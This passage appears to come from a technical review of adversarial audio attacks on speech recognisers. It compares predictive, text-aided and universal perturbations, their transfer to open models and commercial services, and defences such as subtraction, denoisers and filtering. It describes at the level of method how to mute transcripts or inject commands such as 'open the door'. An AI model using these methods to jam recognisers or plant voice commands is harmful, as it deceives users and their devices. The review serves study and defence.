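| Universal | 17.21 / 14.45 | 10.62 / 13.14 | 9.99 / 10.05 |
| Sound only | 14.52 / 12.58 | 13.42 / 14.82 | 11.11 / 19.85 |
| True words | 21.42 / 19.01 | 23.40 / 16.47 | 12.94 / 12.44 |
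| Text-aided | 18.89 / 32.72 | 18.95 / 22.69 | 11.32 / 20.57 |

PGD, which involves no training, gives almost identical figures within each pair, so the recordings and windows match. The universal perturbation differs by up to 2.8 points, although it uses nothing the attacker heard. Presumably Xie and colleagues optimised a new one for each setting, in which case the gap is the difference between two training runs. The true-words attack does worse in all three pairs when the attacker has heard more speech, once by 7 points. More speech should never hurt a well-trained system, so the noise is at least several points.

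Only the text-aided attack gains from fresh speech in every pair, by 4 to 14 points. This may not be a real benefit of fresh speech, because the paper also tested three alternative generators that combine the same sound and text differently, and in five of their nine pairs the attacker who waited did better.

Scores for the alternatives can swing widely. Two of them differ only in whether the network receives a tag separating heard text from guessed text. After three seconds of listening, the version with the tag scores 24.13% at a half-second delay and the version without it scores 11.48%. At a one-second delay the order flips, to 12.35% and 20.91%, which the tag would not be expected to cause.

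Xie and colleagues acknowledge the instability at nonzero delays and attribute it to the difficulty of optimising against a CTC loss. However, they trained with one fixed random seed, so each figure comes from a single run. Their confidence intervals cover variation between test recordings but not between training runs. For example, with one second of listening and a half-second delay, the sound-only attack beats the text-aided one, and the intervals don't overlap. Xie and colleagues suspect an interaction with the generator's compression stage, but the sound-only attack has the same stage, so luck in training is the simpler explanation.

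The headline figure of 35.63% is the highest score among six text-aided designs that the paper reports in the same setting. The other five scored from 19.70% to 28.31%. Picking the best of several noisy runs gives a figure that is too high on average, even if the winning design is truly better.

Averaging over the final design and its three main alternatives reduces the noise. Text-aided attacks then average 21.0% with no delay, 19.4% at half a second and 17.4% at one second, while the sound-only attack scores 15.6%, 17.1% and 14.2%. So at equal delays the text probably adds about two to five points. Repeating the runs with five or ten seeds would settle the question. At roughly 15 hours of graphics-card time per run, this would be feasible for the settings that matter.

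### Is it the guess that helps?

The text helps less when Llama has more speech to predict from, the opposite of what we would expect if its predictions made the attack stronger. With no delay, the text adds 20.5 points after one second of listening, 20.1 after two, 7.9 after three and 0.7 after four. One second of speech holds about three words, too few to predict the next eight or nine words of an audiobook.

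Xie and colleagues examine this in an appendix. Doubling the number of vectors in the compression stage mostly made results worse, though it also disrupted the decoder. Processing sound and text separately made results worse in every case. They also checked that the generators for long listening times had finished training. They conclude that text becomes less valuable as the attacker hears more, and that a long stretch of clean speech also helps the recogniser resist the attack.

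The first half of that conclusion restates the puzzle without explaining it. Another possibility is that the generator mainly uses the transcript of what was said and Llama's continuation adds little. No baseline keeps the transcript but drops the guess, or replaces the guess with one from another sentence. Either test would show whether the language model is needed. If it isn't, the attack could run without Llama in about 10 milliseconds, which would make the no-delay column nearly attainable.

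### What a three-second window can do

The error rates in this comparison look low compared with the 80% or 100% in earlier sections, largely because the perturbation lasts three seconds and the error rate covers the whole utterance. At just under three words a second, the perturbation covers eight or nine words. If the recogniser gets all of those wrong in a ten-second sentence of 28 words, the word error rate is about 30%, plus its usual mistakes elsewhere. An attack can exceed this only by making the recogniser insert extra words or make more mistakes outside the three-second window.

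As expected, the attack works better on shorter utterances. In the headline setting, the median error rate was 93.3% for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for those of 16 words or more. Common Voice clips are shorter still, at 5.3 seconds on average, and the same generator raised the median clip's error rate by 183 points, which is possible only if the recogniser inserts a great many words. Wav2Vec 2.0 is also much less accurate on these recordings to begin with, with a 26% error rate without any attack.

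The window also explains part of the puzzle about listening time. A recording has to last long enough for the listening, the delay and the window. With no delay, 1,850 recordings are long enough for one second of listening, but only the longest 1,051 are long enough for four. The three-second window covers a smaller share of these longer recordings, which is probably the main reason PGD's error rate falls steadily from 17.0% to 12.2% across the four listening times. Xie and colleagues mention the changing set of recordings as a caveat, but they attribute the decline mostly to properties of recognisers and text.

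The three-second limit weakens a universal perturbation most, because an attacker could otherwise play it from the first word to the last. The limit makes the comparison a fair test of information, but it leaves out the main practical reason for using a universal perturbation.

### Why does Neural Voice Camouflage do so badly here?

Chiquier and colleagues reported a word error rate of 80.2% for Neural Voice Camouflage. Xie and colleagues rebuilt it and measured rates between 2.2% and 12.2%, in a test that differed from the original in nearly every way. With the original's timing of two seconds of listening and a half-second delay, the rebuilt version gets 4.4%, barely above the rate for clean speech.

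| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | DeepSpeech, 11.3% errors on clean speech | Wav2Vec 2.0, 2% errors |
| Input | the latest two seconds, renewed every half-second | the first one to four seconds, once |
| Output | half-second sounds until the speaker stops | one three-second stretch |
| Loudness | peak at most 0.008 of the speech's peak | 20 dB below the speech |
| Training | 4 passes over 100 hours of speech, 32 recordings at a time | 4 passes over the same speech, 4 recordings at a time |

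Loudness can't be the reason, because the new test allows perturbations at least 8 dB louder by the rough conversion used earlier, and louder perturbations should do more damage.

In a ten-second recording, the original attack is active for the last 7.5 seconds and the rebuilt one for 3 seconds, or 40% as long. If the added errors shrank in proportion to the active time, the original's 69 added points on DeepSpeech would become about 28, still well above the rebuilt version's 0 to 10.

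Wav2Vec 2.0 is a harder target than DeepSpeech, but that doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap. Chiquier and colleagues also played their DeepSpeech attack to Wav2Vec 2.0 without retraining it, and the word error rate rose from 3.8% to 28.0%. Reducing that 24-point increase to 40% of its size leaves about 10 points, or an error rate near 12%. The version trained against Wav2Vec 2.0, which was allowed to be louder, averages 5.8% over its 12 settings. The 12% estimate is rough, and the two groups may not have used the same version of Wav2Vec 2.0. Still, an attack trained against Wav2Vec 2.0 shouldn't do half as well as one built for a different recogniser, which suggests that the training is the problem.

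The training might have gone badly for several reasons. The original network learned to turn two seconds of speech into half a second of sound, and a 12.7-second training recording gives it about twenty examples. In the new test, each recording gives only one example, with a three-second target. The new network's sound also has to reach up to four seconds past the end of its input, compared with one second for the original. The learning rate is the one Chiquier and colleagues chose for DeepSpeech with batches eight times as large. With two seconds of input and no delay, the new network scored 2.16%, against 2.02% for clean speech, which suggests that it learned nothing.

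The claim that the Semantic Gambit triples the damage of the best earlier live attack is based on a comparison with this rebuilt version. The sound-only attack is a better baseline, because it shares a generator and a training procedure with the text-aided attack and did learn to disrupt Wav2Vec 2.0. At the one-second delay, the text-aided attack causes an error rate 1.2 times that of the sound-only attack.

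## Do these attacks work on recognisers they were not built against?

Nearly every attack described so far relied on a copy of the recogniser it targeted. Someone who wants to stop a stranger's phone from transcribing a conversation doesn't know which recogniser the phone uses, and companies don't usually publish the networks behind their transcription services. The attacker therefore has to compute the perturbation on an available recogniser, called the surrogate, and play it to the real one, called the victim. A perturbation that still works on the victim is said to transfer.

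In tests on open models, the universal, predictive and text-aided attacks each kept between a third and a little over half of their effect when used on a different recogniser, but the text-aided attack had almost no effect on Whisper. Attacks designed to transfer between recognisers do better, even against commercial services, but they either use sounds about as loud as the speaker or louder, or resynthesise the speaker's voice.

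### Why is a chosen text harder to transfer?

A targeted sound transfers only if the victim network responds to it in nearly the same way as the network it was built against, while an untargeted sound can succeed by causing any transcription error. For example, if a sound controls each word of the victim's transcript half the time, independently, an untargeted attack causes a word error rate of about 50%, but a targeted attack with a four-word command gets all four words right in only one transcript out of 16.

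*Watch What You Pretrain For* makes a similar point by counting possible outcomes. A targeted attack on a common image benchmark has to reach one of ten labels, while a five-word English text is one of about 10²⁶ possibilities. The paper therefore calls speech attacks "very targeted" and predicts that an equally precise image attack would also transfer badly.

Targeted attacks have rarely transferred to other recognisers in published tests. According to *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), earlier work showed that targeted perturbations optimised for DeepSpeech 2 fail even on a copy of the same network that differs only in its random training seed. *SoK* (2020), an overview of attacks on voice systems, notes that most papers never tested transfer and that most of those that did had little success.

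*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) is more optimistic about transfer. It argues that a perturbation's robustness may matter more than the similarity of the two models, since a fragile perturbation fits the quirks of one network. With more robust perturbations, 5 of 10 commands transferred to other recognisers at a moderate loudness. But the test searched the ten most likely transcripts from DeepSpeech and the five most likely from Microsoft's service, so some of these commands may not have been the recogniser's first choice.

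*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) also aims to reduce overfitting, by steering the perturbation towards basic acoustic features taken from general-purpose speech models. It reports significantly better transfer to two commercial services and one open model.

### Three attacks on open models

Neekhara and colleagues, Chiquier and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues each tested their attack on a second recogniser, but they scored it differently. To compare them, the table subtracts the errors made on clean speech, then gives the errors added on the second recogniser (the victim) as a share of those added on the recogniser the attack was built against (the surrogate). The universal attack's figures are character error rates, and the others are word error rates.

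| Attack | Surrogate: clean → attacked | Victim: clean → attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, −38 dB | DeepSpeech: 0% → 82% | WaveNet: 0% → 37% | 45% |
| Universal, −30 dB | DeepSpeech: 0% → 107% | WaveNet: 0% → 60% | 56% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | DeepSpeech: 11.3% → 80.2% | Wav2Vec 2.0: 3.8% → 28.0% | 35% |
| Semantic Gambit, 1 s delay | Wav2Vec 2.0: 2.0% → 17.0% | HuBERT: 2.0% → 9.1% | 48% |
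| Semantic Gambit, 1 s delay | Wav2Vec 2.0: 2.0% → 17.0% | Whisper-small: 4.0% → 4.3% | 2% |

For the universal attack, the error rates on clean audio are zero because Neekhara and colleagues measure errors against the recogniser's own transcript of that audio. They do not report WaveNet's accuracy on clean audio.

The perturbations succeeded on 26.97% of transcripts on WaveNet at the quietest of four settings and 63.28% at the loudest. On DeepSpeech, they succeeded on 72.49% and 88.24%. The last increase in loudness added 21 points on WaveNet, but success on DeepSpeech had already levelled off, so the 56% in the table overstates how well the attack works. The perturbations were compared with random noise only on DeepSpeech, so it's unclear how much of the 63% random noise of the same loudness would have caused.

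Chiquier and colleagues tested white noise as a control. Noise as loud as Neural Voice Camouflage raised Wav2Vec 2.0's word error rate from 3.8% to only 3.9%, while the attack raised it to 28.0%, so the increase came from the design of the sound. White noise 16 dB louder than the attack raised the error rate to 22.0%, and noise 22 dB louder raised it to 70.3%. The transferred attack therefore had the same effect on Wav2Vec 2.0 as white noise roughly 17 dB louder.

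An attacker with access to the victim model still does much better. PGD computed on Wav2Vec 2.0 itself raised the word error rate to 44.4%, even though each perturbation was computed from one stretch of speech and applied to the next.

The paper's character error rates for Wav2Vec 2.0 look wrong. In all seven conditions, from clean speech to offline PGD, they are between 20% and 23% of the word error rate, while on DeepSpeech they range from about 30% to 68% of it. Mistakenly dividing the number of wrong words by the number of letters would produce a nearly constant ratio like this. We therefore can't tell whether the 28% of words that Wav2Vec 2.0 got wrong were unrecognisable or off by a letter.

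### HuBERT and Whisper

Xie and colleagues tested attacks built on Wav2Vec 2.0 against two other recognisers, HuBERT and Whisper-small, of which HuBERT is much more similar to Wav2Vec 2.0. Both HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 are CTC models that take in the raw waveform. They learned mostly from unlabelled speech and were then trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Whisper-small is an encoder-decoder model that learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio.

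The text-aided attack caused an error rate of at most 19.05% on HuBERT, with no delay, which a live attacker can't achieve. In that setting, the median error rate within the three attacked seconds was 55.6%. With a one-second delay, the average error rate over the whole utterance was 9.1%.

A universal sound computed on Wav2Vec 2.0 did nearly as well as the text-aided attack, averaging 7.7% on HuBERT at the same delay. The text-aided attack's lead was 4.7 points on Wav2Vec 2.0 but only 1.5 points on HuBERT, which is less than the differences between identical training runs in this paper. Access to the speaker's audio may therefore help very little against a recogniser the attack was not built on, though this test limited the universal sound to three seconds.

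Xie and colleagues also trained the attack on HuBERT and tested it on Wav2Vec 2.0. They report that Wav2Vec 2.0 is the better surrogate, perhaps because its training encourages features that are easier to separate. The averages with no delay fit this claim, at 14.7% in one direction and 7.5% in the other. With a one-second delay, the setting a live attacker could use, they are 9.1% and 8.2%, so the choice of surrogate hardly matters.

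None of the attacks worked on Whisper-small. The tests covered the text-aided attack with either surrogate, a version that received the true upcoming words, and a universal sound. Average word error rates were between 4.37% and 4.58%, compared with about 4% on clean speech, and the highest of the 48 results was 5.31%. The median error rate within the attacked three seconds was zero in every test.

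They offer three likely reasons:

- Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to fill in a damaged one.
- Whisper takes in a spectrogram instead of the raw waveform, so a sound shaped around Wav2Vec 2.0's first layers may have no equivalent effect.
- Whisper's encoder looks at 30 seconds of audio at once, including the clean speech on both sides of the attacked stretch.

They conclude that the gap between CTC and encoder-decoder models is a property of the victim's architecture. This is too strong, because all four attacks used the same loudness, the same three-second window and CTC surrogates. Whisper isn't robust in general, since white-box PGD garbles its transcripts with much quieter perturbations. *Whispering Under the Eaves* and *DUAP*, which use stronger distortion over the whole utterance, both report attacks that transfer between CTC and encoder-decoder models.

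### Attacks designed to transfer

The first targeted universal attack on commercial services, by its makers' account, was CommanderUAP. Its surrogate was Kaldi, an older kind of recogniser in which a network labels each frame with a small unit of sound and other components assemble these units into words. Sun and colleagues looked for a sound $\mu$ that minimises

$$\big\| g(x + \mu + n) - b \big\|_1$$

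where $g$ gives the sequence of units for the attacked speech, $n$ is random noise, and $b$ is the sequence for a synthetic voice speaking the command.

Their original two-part sound transferred poorly, which they attributed to overfitting and to the limits that kept the sound inconspicuous. To improve transfer, they dropped the part that made speech register as noise and repeated the command two or three times to fill the 2.5-second clip. They also relaxed the penalty on frequencies that people hear well. At each optimisation step, they set a random 30% of the sound's samples to zero so the sound couldn't depend on fine detail.

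AudioShield, the attack in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, protects people whose calls someone might intercept and transcribe. The software sits between the microphone and the calling program, so it can replace the speech instead of playing a sound over it. An encoder $E$ turns the speech into a compact numerical code, the software adds a fixed perturbation $\delta$ to that code, and a decoder $D$ turns the result back into audio:

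$$x' = D\big(E(x) + \delta\big)$$

The perturbation is universal, but the resulting change in the waveform depends on the speech. The researchers trained it with DeepSpeech 2 as the surrogate, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,p}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(D(E(x)+\delta+p)),\, t\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(z_t, \delta)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tau$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $t$ is a phrase such as "open the door", $z_t$ is the code of a synthetic voice saying it, and $p$ is random noise. The second term pulls the perturbation towards $z_t$.

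AudioShield is trained towards a target phrase, but the researchers count any badly garbled transcript as a success. Its use of targeted training seems to contradict the finding that targeted attacks transfer poorly. One explanation is that an untargeted loss lets the optimiser exploit any weakness of the surrogate, including ones that no other recogniser shares. Aiming at a phrase gives the sound speech-like features, which other recognisers also respond to, though not precisely enough to output the phrase. AudioShield's own tests support this, as adding the second term raised its success rate on iFlytek and Alibaba from about 55% of recordings to about 80%.

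Some of the same researchers also worked on a perturbation that attacks speech and speaker recognition together. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, consider voice assistants that check who is speaking before obeying a command. A single sound, mixed into the speech, has to ruin the transcript and make the speech sound like one chosen person. They train it with Whisper-small and three speaker recognisers as surrogates:

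$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{hearing}}$$

The last term penalises any part of the sound that the speech doesn't mask. The three speaker recognisers' losses differ in size, so the training rescales each loss by its own running average and spread to stop one from dominating.

The paper reports that the gradients of the two goals are nearly at right angles, as evidence that the goals are compatible. This is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. The attack's results on both tasks are better evidence.

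### Results on commercial services

A test on a commercial service is more realistic than a test on an open model, since the attacker can't see the network. But it is harder to repeat, because the company can replace the network at any time. The *DUAP* paper cites the services as they stood in November 2025. The table gives success rates as percentages of test recordings.

| Attack | Google | Amazon | iFlytek | Baidu | Tencent | Alibaba |
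|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderUAP (2024) | – | – | 66.6 | 48.6 | 13.2 | 24.6 |
| Neekhara and colleagues' universal attack, retested in 2025 | 31.1 | 32.3 | 74.6 | – | – | 58.2 |
| AudioShield (2025) | 90.6 | 77.8 | 80.1 | – | – | 81.1 |
| DUAP (2026) | – | – | 60.0 | – | 84.0 | 84.2 |

CommanderUAP's score counts transcripts that contain the chosen command. The other attacks' scores count transcripts with a character error rate of at least 50%, so CommanderUAP's lower figures are for a harder task.

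AudioShield raised the share of words that the four tested services got wrong from between 2.6% and 4.1% on clean speech to between 83% and 90%. The researchers left out recordings for which a service returned nothing, treating them as detected attacks. The results in the table use "open the door" as the training phrase, one of the best of the ten they tried. On iFlytek, the average over all ten phrases was 70.6%.

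The older universal attack succeeded more than twice as often on iFlytek as on Google or Amazon, so a high success rate on one service is weak evidence of a high rate on another.

AudioShield, which was built on a CTC model, also succeeded on 77.2% of recordings with Qwen-Audio, 80.0% with MooER (another recogniser with a language-model decoder) and 85.4% with Whisper-large-v3. DUAP was built on Whisper-small and succeeded on all 150 test recordings with DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model. These attacks therefore transferred between CTC models and Whisper in both directions.

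DUAP's results on speaker recognition are even stronger. Three recognisers not used in its training identified between 99.9% and 100% of 800 recordings as the chosen person, one of 81 enrolled speakers. This targeted attack transfers almost perfectly, but its target is one of 81 labels rather than any possible sentence.

### What does transfer cost in loudness?

The AudioShield researchers argue that earlier universal attacks are too noisy. To support this, they used 49 human listeners and NISQA, a program that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. Clean speech scored 3.99 on NISQA.

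| Attack, all tested in 2025 | NISQA | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues' universal attack | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| Zong and colleagues' targeted attack | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| AdvDDoS, a 2023 universal attack also built for transfer | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| AudioShield | 2.45 | 2.91 |

AudioShield sounds better than the others but clearly worse than clean speech. These scores measure quality, not whether people can follow the words. Because AudioShield resynthesises the voice, it could also make the words harder for people to understand, and this would still count as a success against the recogniser. Asking people to transcribe the altered speech, as Chiquier and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether they can still understand it.

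In a live test with ten recordings, the quality scores were higher, at 3.54 on NISQA and 3.12 from listeners, and each of four services garbled 8 or 9 of the 10 transcripts. Over Zoom, the average success rate was 80%. AudioShield delays the speech by 409 milliseconds, while mixing in a precomputed sound takes about 6 milliseconds. The researchers find the delay acceptable, though callers would probably notice it. AudioShield also can't protect a conversation in a room, where the microphone picks up the speaker's real voice.

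DUAP mixes its sound into the speech, so its loudness is easier to compare. Its signal-to-noise ratio is −6.96 dB, so the perturbation has about five times the energy of the speech. The perturbations in Xie and colleagues' attacks, at 20 dB, had a hundredth of the speech's energy. Neural Voice Camouflage was at least 28 dB below the speech by the rough conversion used earlier, and the universal perturbation that reached 63.28% on WaveNet was at least 16 dB below it.

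DUAP's paper still claims superior imperceptibility, because Zong and colleagues' attack and AdvDDoS were louder in its tests, at −21.83 dB and −10.22 dB respectively. But DUAP's NISQA score is 1.63, which is poor. The term meant to hide the added sound under the speech had almost no effect, since removing it changed the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 0.1 dB and the NISQA score by less than 0.01.

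Loudness probably explains much of DUAP's success. Ordinary noise at −7 dB might garble many transcripts on its own, but the paper doesn't report testing it. The closest thing to a control is a version trained only to fool the speaker recognisers. At 3.3 dB, it still garbled an average of 23.6% of transcripts across the five speech recognisers.

The results for Zong and colleagues' sound also show how much loudness matters. In the 2025 tests, it succeeded on 50.3% of recordings with iFlytek and 51.1% with Alibaba. In DUAP's tests, with the sound at −21.83 dB, it succeeded on every recording with both. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but a sound with 150 times the energy of the speech can succeed while exploiting little that is specific to the recogniser.

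Making CommanderUAP transfer had different drawbacks. The white-box version was about as loud as the speech, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 0.03 dB. The transfer version averages 0.38 dB across the paper's individual results, although the table gives 0.62 dB. The two versions therefore have similar energy, but the transfer version has more of it at frequencies the ear hears well. The success rate on Kaldi also fell from 64.6% to 31.4%, though the two versions used partly different commands.

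### Does a chosen text ever transfer?

CommanderUAP is the only universal attack here that made a recogniser it was not built against output words the attacker chose. Its success varied widely by command and service. "Take a picture" appeared in 71% of Alibaba's transcripts but only 4% of Tencent's, while "turn on the light" appeared in 59% of Tencent's but 5% of Alibaba's. Tencent's service often labelled the noisy recordings "null".

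The attack counted as a success if the transcript contained the command at least once, although the sound repeated it two or three times. The transcript could also include other words from the speaker, whereas Lu and colleagues and Zong and colleagues required the whole transcript to match. A voice assistant might still act on a command surrounded by other words, but a false line in meeting minutes would be easier to spot.

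People might also hear the command in the transfer version. Fifty listeners in Sun and colleagues' survey couldn't write down a single word of the command, but they heard the white-box version. The transfer version skips the first stage and builds the sound directly from the command, which Sun and colleagues report lets people hear the command clearly.

The sound may therefore transfer partly because, like the earlier targeted sounds, it resembles a distorted recording of the command. The success rates support this, since the command appeared in 66.6% of iFlytek's transcripts but only 31.4% of those from Kaldi, the recogniser the sound was built on. Sun and colleagues suspect that iFlytek's model is related to Kaldi, which could explain why the attack works on iFlytek but not why it works better there. The resemblance could explain the difference, because a better recogniser would be better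 at picking out a real voice from noise.

AudioShield and DUAP don't claim to transfer a chosen text. In AudioShield's examples, the attack was trained to produce "open the door", but iFlytek transcribed one sentence as "most of the time" and another as "all right so". Neither transcription is related to the speaker's words or the target phrase.

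## What can a recogniser do against these attacks?

An attacker who keeps playing the same sound gives others many chances to record it. Chiquier and colleagues argue, without testing it, that universal sounds are therefore a weak way to protect a conversation, because an eavesdropper can subtract the sound from the recording. Wang and colleagues make the same argument about repeating VSMask's opening sound. Subtracting the sound is trivial when a program has mixed it into a file, but much harder when it has crossed a room.

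The defender may be an honest operator trying to stop a sound from muting or rewriting the recogniser's transcripts. With Neural Voice Camouflage, the defender is an eavesdropper trying to recover the speaker's words.

### What subtraction needs

In a digital test, the defender slides a copy of the sound along the recording until the two match, then subtracts it sample by sample. In a room, the microphone records

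$$w[t] = x[t] + (h * \delta)[t-\tau]$$

where $x$ is the speech, $\delta$ is the attacker's sound, $\tau$ is its moment of arrival, and $h$ is the room impulse response, which also determines how loud the sound is at the microphone. To recover $x$, the defender needs all three of the others.

The waveform $\delta$ is the easiest to get if the attacker reuses it. The defender can record it during a pause in speech, or line up many recordings and average them, because the same sound is in each recording while the speech varies. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the energy of the sound. Averaging 1,000 recordings would reduce the speech to a tenth of the sound's energy.

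A small error in volume does little harm. If the defender's copy is 10% too loud, a tenth of the sound's amplitude remains, a reduction of 20 dB. A small error in timing does much more harm. If the copy is late by $e$ seconds, the amplitude left at frequency $f$ is $2\sin(\pi f e)$ times the original. For an error of one sample, that is 39% at 1,000 Hz, and above about 2,700 Hz the subtraction makes the sound louder. Moving a phone by two centimetres can cause an error of this size.

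The defender can estimate the room's effect by finding the filter that makes the known sound best match the recording. But the filter also fits some of the speech, which causes an error. If the filter has $L$ samples and the sound has $N$, the energy of this error is about $L/N$ of the speech's, treating speech as random noise. Neekhara and colleagues' universal sound has 150,000 samples, and a filter covering a quarter of a second of echoes has 4,000, so the error is 2.7% of the speech's energy. If the speech is 20 dB louder than the attacker's sound, the sound has only 1% of the speech's energy, so subtracting the estimate would add more interference than it removed. If the sound repeated ten times and nobody moved, the error would fall to 0.27%. The leftover error might also do less harm than the original sound, because it wasn't optimised to fool the recogniser.

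Detecting the sound is much easier than removing it. Under the same assumption and without echoes, a correlation with the known 150,000 samples would be nearly 40 standard deviations above chance at 20 dB. Echoes and the uneven spectrum of speech would reduce this, but the margin is large. Detection is enough for a voice assistant, which can ignore the command, but not for an eavesdropper who wants to know what was said.

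An attacker can avoid both defences by switching between many sounds. A new universal sound takes about an hour of computing at the speed measured for the encoder-only attack on Qwen2-Audio, so an attacker could prepare dozens and play each one only a few times.

### Why is a changing sound harder to remove?

Neural Voice Camouflage computes a new half-second sound from the latest two seconds of speech, so a recording of one sound doesn't help remove the next. Xie and colleagues compute their sound from the speech and a language model's prediction, so it also changes with each utterance.

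Filtering by frequency doesn't help much either. Chiquier and colleagues point out that a defender can filter out jamming confined to particular frequencies, such as ultrasound. But in their spectrograms, the predicted sounds resemble formants, the bands of strong frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another, so a filter that removed those bands would remove the speech too.

An eavesdropper with a copy of the camouflage network might still be able to subtract its output. The first 2.5 seconds of speech are unprotected, and the network computes the first camouflage sound from only the first two seconds. The eavesdropper could run the network on those two seconds, subtract the result from the next stretch of audio, and use the recovered speech to compute the sounds that follow. In a digital mixture this should work exactly. In a room, the eavesdropper's microphone picks up the voice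 from a different position, so the network's output would differ a little and the errors would build up. Keeping the network secret or adding random numbers to its input would block this method. The published defence tests don't include this method.

### How Neural Voice Camouflage fared against three defences

Chiquier and colleagues tested a language model that steers DeepSpeech towards real words and likely sentences, a denoiser that cleans the audio first, and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they trained DeepSpeech further on batches of half clean recordings and half recordings attacked with three-step PGD.

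The table gives word error rates except in the last column. The white noise has 12.5 times the peak amplitude of the attack.

| Recogniser | Clean speech | White noise | Offline PGD | Predictive attack | Predictive attack, character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 11.3% | 47.1% | 100.9% | 80.2% | 51.4% |
| With a language model | 9.6% | 30.7% | 100.5% | 87.6% | 49.0% |
| With a denoiser | 12.1% | 12.2% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 24.5% |
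| After adversarial training | 18.7% | 19.3% | 82.8% | 52.5% | 29.0% |

The language model raised the word error rate under attack. Chiquier and colleagues found that it often split a non-existent word into two real ones, which adds an error. They report a similar trend in character errors, but their table shows a slight fall, from 51.4% to 49.0%. So the language model changed the kind of errors more than it changed how much of the speech the recogniser got right.

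The denoiser and adversarial training each removed about half of the errors that the attack added, cutting them from 68.9 points to 34.9 and 33.8 respectively. Both made DeepSpeech almost immune to white noise, so withstanding ordinary noise doesn't reliably show that a recogniser can withstand this attack. The denoiser is the better choice for an eavesdropper because it barely affects clean speech, while adversarial training adds 7.4 points to the error rate on clean speech. Chiquier and colleagues say most real systems don't use adversarial training because of this loss of accuracy.

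With the denoiser, DeepSpeech transcribed at least 53% of the words correctly, which is probably enough to follow the subject of a conversation. An eavesdropper could do better by switching to Wav2Vec 2.0, where the same attack caused an error rate of only 28.0%.

Chiquier and colleagues retrained their network with the denoiser in place, so 47.0% measures an attack adapted to that defence. The paper is inconsistent about adversarial training. According to the method description, the network was retrained against the hardened DeepSpeech, but according to the discussion of the results, the attack works "even without retraining". The discussion also puts the attack's losses at 20.7 points of word error and 31.6 of character error, while the table implies 27.7 and 22.4. The text and the table may describe different versions of the attack. If 52.5% comes from the version without retraining, a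 retrained attack would probably do more damage.

Against the denoiser, offline PGD did less damage than the predictive attack (28.0% compared with 47.0%), even though it had the entire recording and 30 gradient steps, up from 10 in the undefended test. PGD must have missed a much stronger attack, as it did in the comparison by Xie and colleagues. The more likely explanation is that the denoiser makes it hard for PGD to find a good perturbation, although Chiquier and colleagues take the result as evidence that denoisers are very effective at removing PGD attacks. Testing the denoiser only with PGD would have made it look far safer than it is.

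### Defences tried on prepended sounds

A prepended sound doesn't overlap with the speech, so a defender could cut it off if the recogniser could tell where it ended. The experiments have tested the simpler defence of processing the whole recording to try to stop the sound from working.

Wong and Shen tested mu-law compression against a 0.64-second sound that muted the English-only version of Whisper's smallest model on every test recording. Telephone networks use this compression to store loud samples more coarsely than quiet ones. It had no effect, which is unsurprising because their formulas include no rounding, so decompressing returns the original sound. Even with rounding to 8 bits, a sample at the sound's amplitude limit of 0.005 would change by at most about 4%.

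A low-pass filter, which weakens frequencies above a cut-off, did better:

| Cut-off | Empty transcripts under attack | Word error rate under attack | Word error rate, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 56.9% |
| 7.5 kHz | 99.5% | 99.7% | 56.4% |
| 7.25 kHz | 55% | 78.6% | 56.5% |
| 7 kHz | 35% | 79.5% | 56.2% |
| 6.5 kHz | 37% | 71.7% | 57.0% |
| 6 kHz | 55.5% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
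| 5.5 kHz | 68.5% | 84.6% | 56.9% |
| 5 kHz | 55% | 78.6% | 56.3% |

The best setting recovered about two thirds of the transcripts without making transcripts of clean speech worse, but the recovered transcripts still had more errors than normal. Oddly, 5.5 kHz left almost twice as many transcripts empty as 7 kHz, even though a lower cut-off removes more of the attacker's sound. A filter also shifts the timing of frequencies near its cut-off, so the result may depend on how each setting disturbs this particular sound. Wong and Shen don't explain why the clean error rate is 57% here, well above the 37% they report for the same model elsewhere. They describe the filter only as a potential defence.

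The decoding method can matter too. Ma and colleagues compared greedy decoding with beam search in attacks on speech models with a language-model decoder. On Granite-Speech, a 3.2-second sound muted 98.5% of recordings with greedy decoding but 46.0% with beam search. Greedy decoding stops if the sound makes end-of-text the most likely first token, whereas beam search keeps other first tokens and may find a longer transcript that scores better overall.

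But the recovered text isn't necessarily correct. With a 1.6-second sound, beam search cut the share of empty transcripts from 74.0% to 17.3%, but the word error rate stayed almost the same, at 68.7% and 69.4%, because the model wrote wrong words where it had previously written nothing. On Qwen2-Audio, beam search made no difference, and the 3.2-second sound still muted 99.9% of recordings. Beam search didn't protect Whisper either. Raina and colleagues muted nearly every recording even with Whisper using beam search with five candidates.

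Liu and colleagues report that adding short bursts, such as clicks, claps or brief tones, to the opening audio noticeably lowers their attack's success rate. They suggest that a server could add such bursts to the first second of every recording. They give no figures for the attack's success or for the harm to honest speakers, whose first words would also have bursts added. Steady white noise at a moderate level barely reduced the success rate, because they had trained their sounds to withstand it.

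### Proposed checks on the opening audio

Liu and colleagues also propose several defences without testing them. A service that transcribes many people's speech could check the first second of each recording for a recurring sound. It could compare spectra or the output of a general-purpose speech network, so it wouldn't need the exact waveform. A recogniser running on one person's phone couldn't do this, because it has no access to other people's recordings.

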